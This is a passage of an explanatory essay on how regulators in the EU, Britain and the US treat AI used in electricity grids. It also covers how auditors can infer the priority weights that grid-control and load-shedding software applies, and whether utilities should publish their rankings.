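The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a record of priorities. It classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. They must keep a technical file that includes what the system "is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of its different parameters. If a learned load-shedding program put hospitals first, its file would need to include that priority.

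The public would probably never see the file, because the maker has to give it only to authorities that request it. The act also exempts critical infrastructure from several of its transparency rules. A household that loses power cannot demand an explanation, unlike people affected by decisions based on most other high-risk systems the act lists. Operators of these grid systems do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the systems are listed in national registers instead of the EU's public database.

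The act may also miss the software that matters most here. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This plausibly covers a program that sheds load to prevent a collapse, but it does not cover one that chooses power stations on an ordinary day, since the grid cannot run without dispatch. The preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the act does not cover a plain list of feeders and probably does not cover Germany's software for curtailing renewables last.

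The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays them until December 2027.

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI Use in the Energy Sector* in May 2025. The guidance asks companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable, and recommends clear lines of responsibility, risk assessment and suitably trained staff. It is broader than most because it covers fairness, which a load-shedding program could easily violate. But it adds no legal duties, and a company could follow it carefully without disclosing how its software ranks consumers.

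American guidance concentrates on security and reliability. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, outlines the federal cybersecurity agency's principles for using AI in industrial control systems, beginning with understanding the technology and considering whether to use it at all. NERC, which sets reliability standards, has published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations, and the American Public Power Association has summarised it for its members.

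The American rule that has revealed the most about priorities requires market operators to put terms that significantly affect their service into a public tariff. The rule does not mention AI, but FERC used it to make California's grid operator publish its penalty prices.

| Rule | Safety risks | Priority ranking | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's order | Yes, through company policies | Only if a company volunteers it | The regulator |
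| EU AI Act | Yes, for learned safety components | Yes, as part of the technical file | Authorities, on request |
| Ofgem's guidance | Recommended | Not specifically | Mostly the company |
| US cybersecurity principles | Recommended | No | Mostly the company |
| FERC's tariff rule | No | Yes, if it significantly affects service | Everyone |

The tariff rule works better because it depends on how a number affects customers, not on the technology that produces it. A penalty price has the same effect whether an engineer typed it in or a program learned it. But the rule covers only what FERC regulates, which excludes a local utility's choice of feeders.

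### Inferring a weight from two choices

An auditor who can't read a program's objective may still be able to estimate it. Suppose a controller relieves an overloaded line on two days. On Monday it can cut either 60 MW of gas or 10 MW of wind, and it cuts the gas. On Thursday the available gas plant is farther from the line, so the choice is between 120 MW of gas and 10 MW of wind, and the controller cuts the wind.

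Let w be the weight the controller gives a megawatt of lost wind, where a megawatt of lost gas has a weight of 1. Cutting the wind is a loss of 10w on either day. On Monday the controller chose a loss of 60 over a loss of 10w, so w is at least 6. On Thursday it chose a loss of 10w over a loss of 120, so w is at most 12. The controller therefore weights a megawatt of lost wind between 6 and 12 times as heavily as a megawatt of lost gas.

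Further choices narrow the range:

| Choice | Implied limit | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 60 MW of gas to spare 10 MW of wind | w ≥ 6 | 6 or more |
| Cut 10 MW of wind to spare 120 MW of gas | w ≤ 12 | 6 to 12 |
| Cut 90 MW of gas to spare 10 MW of wind | w ≥ 9 | 9 to 12 |
| Cut 10 MW of wind to spare 105 MW of gas | w ≤ 10.5 | 9 to 10.5 |

The auditor learns something new about w only from close calls. If a controller cuts 20 MW of gas to spare 10 MW of wind, w must be at least 2, which the auditor already knew. An auditor who has only the logs must wait for close calls to occur, but one with a test copy of the program can create them by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Each test halves the range, so six tests narrow it from between 6 and 12 to a width of less than 0.1.

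This would be useful in Germany, where wind farm owners cannot check whether grid operators apply the legal factor of ten. If operators released the options that the software compared, an outsider could test the factor without seeing the program.

### Ethics2Vec

Bontempi's Ethics2Vec extends this reasoning to programs whose choices aren't simple trade-offs between two quantities. It is named after Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that a computer can compare them. Ethics2Vec does the same for a program's behaviour, using numbers that describe how the risks people care about would change if the program behaved slightly differently. The method assumes that the program's behaviour is the best possible for some weighted sum of those risks. If so, a small change in behaviour must bring as much harm as benefit, and the weights can be inferred from that balance.

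The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a program gives each feeder a score before a storm and sends a crew to inspect those above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, a wasted visit to a sound feeder or a missed visit to one that then fails. If W is the harm of a wasted visit and M the harm of a missed failure, Bontempi shows that

W ÷ M = (change in the share of failures caught ÷ change in the share of sound feeders visited) × (share of feeders that fail ÷ share that do not),

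where both changes result from moving the threshold slightly.

Suppose the utility has 1,000 feeders, of which 100 fail in a typical storm. From past storms, the auditor calculates that a slightly lower threshold would have caught another 2% of the failing feeders and sent crews to another 1% of the sound ones. The formula gives (0.02 ÷ 0.01) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.22. In whole feeders, the lower threshold would have caught 2 more failures but caused 9 more wasted visits. A slightly higher threshold would have involved much the same trade in reverse. The program used neither, so it treats one missed failure as about 4.5 times as bad as one wasted visit.

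The auditor can repeat this comparison for each district. Suppose that in a second district of the same size, with the same number of failures, lowering the threshold would have caught 6 more failures for 9 wasted visits. The program behaves as if a missed failure there were only 1.5 times as bad as a wasted visit, which is a third of the weight it gives a missed failure in the first district.

For decisions on a continuous scale, such as how much energy to hold in reserve, the auditor looks at the effect of one more unit. For example, a battery might back up a clinic and also sell power. Its controller stops adding to the reserve when one more megawatt-hour would cut the chance of an outage at the clinic tonight by 0.01 percentage points and cost €30 in lost sales. This implies a cost of €30 ÷ 0.0001, or €300,000, for an outage at the clinic. The clinic's managers can say whether that sounds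 right, even if they could never have judged the controller's settings directly.

Bontempi tested the method only in simulations. The first had 20 programs that made yes-or-no decisions, each with a different ratio between the two kinds of harm, and the method recovered the ratios. Each program did minimise a weighted sum, so this test confirms the arithmetic but not the assumption that real software behaves this way. The second simulation had ten styles of driving for a 250-kilometre journey that should take four hours, with only two risks, an accident and a late arrival. The method placed aggressive and careful styles at opposite ends of a chart.

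For continuous decisions, Bontempi's own condition implies that the auditor should add up the changes in each risk over the whole journey and then divide one total by the other. The formula printed in the paper adds up the hourly ratios instead, so for four identical hours it would give four times the correct answer.

### When the inference fails

The ratio of 1.5 in the second district may reflect a mistake about facts rather than the discrimination it suggests. The program may have been trained on outages that residents reported by phone, and people in the second district may seldom have called. It would then underestimate how often their feeders fail, even if it gave equal weight to every failure. The program's behaviour and the harm to residents are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Giving the district more weight would correct a bias in values, while a mistake about facts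 requires better data.

An auditor of the controller that spares wind also needs to know which options were physically possible. Perhaps the gas plant could not drop by 120 MW on Thursday without shutting down, so the controller had to cut the wind. Thursday's decision then no longer limits the weight to 12, and the remaining evidence fits any weight of 6 or more, or even a strict order in which no amount of gas can outweigh wind.

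The number also combines everything the program counts. A weight of 8 might reflect concern for the climate, or a contract that makes the operator pay heavily for curtailed wind. If the auditor's list leaves out the contract, its effect will look like a preference for wind power. The same caution applies to consumers. A utility that never switches off a certain feeder may be protecting a nursing home, or it may be holding that feeder in reserve for its automatic relays.

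Some programs do not minimise a weighted sum. Suppose the controller cuts 80 MW of gas to spare 10 MW of wind in March, but cuts 10 MW of wind to spare 70 MW of gas in April. The first choice requires w to be at least 8 and the second requires it to be at most 7, so no single weight fits both. Either something else affected one of the choices, the weight changed between them, or the program follows a rule of thumb. A program that keeps experimenting, like the learning agents from Lyon, will regularly produce such contradictions. An auditor should look for them first, because a consistent set of choices is the best evidence that a weight exists.

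In the case of the car in Naples, the method infers the weight a person would need to hold to approve of the car's driving there, rather than the weight the engineers in Arizona had in mind. The inferred weight is therefore poor evidence against an engineer accused of bias. For a regulator deciding whether to allow a program, it may be more useful than the engineers' intended weight, because the people affected have to live with what the program does.

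### Should utilities publish their rankings?

The first reason to publish the priorities is consent, because people can't object to a priority they have never heard of. Errors such as the one with the apartment towers are also best found before a storm. Publication also helps people claim protection they are entitled to. A family with a breathing machine, or the owner of a gas compressor, will register with the utility only if they know it makes a difference.

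Security is the most serious objection. A map showing which pumping station keeps a large power plant running would help an attacker, which is a reason not to publish the map but hardly applies to the ranking itself. "Hospitals count five times as much as homes" would not help an attacker, because everyone already knows that hospitals matter and where they are. American rules on critical energy infrastructure information already make a similar distinction. They keep detailed engineering data from the public but let people with a legitimate need request it under a confidentiality agreement.

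The second objection is that people will game a rule they can read. If a utility cuts off sites of 50 MW or more first, a company that planned a 52 MW data centre has a good reason to build a 49 MW one instead. Publishing the scores would also tempt a depot's owner to describe it as a clinic. These are real problems, but some can be avoided. If each site has to cut its use in proportion to its size, there is no threshold to stay below, and the utility can check whether a clinic exists.

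Keeping a ranking secret does little to prevent gaming, because anyone who sees enough decisions can infer the rule. A company with twenty large sites and a team of analysts can compare who lost power and when, much as an auditor would, while a household sees only one outage at a time. Secrecy therefore mostly hides the ranking from households, which are the least able to exploit it.

PJM also wanted some gaming of its rule. It hoped that data centres would bring new power stations to escape early cuts, which they could do only if they knew about the rule.

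Vendors have some case for secrecy where their software uses confidential bids, or where they have spent years on a better forecasting method. They have a much weaker case for keeping the weights secret. The algorithm that finds the cheapest plan may be a trade secret, but a software company didn't invent the relative importance of a nursing home and a shopping centre, and shouldn't own it. A utility can require disclosure of the weights in its contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

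The best arrangement is probably to publish the categories, the weights and the name of whoever approved them, keep the feeder maps and medical registers confidential, and give an independent auditor access to all of it. The weights alone could mislead people because their effect depends on the local wiring, so the auditor should also run the program on sample emergencies and publish which types of consumer and which districts would lose power in each. Residents can judge these results without any mathematics, and the vendor doesn't have to reveal its code.
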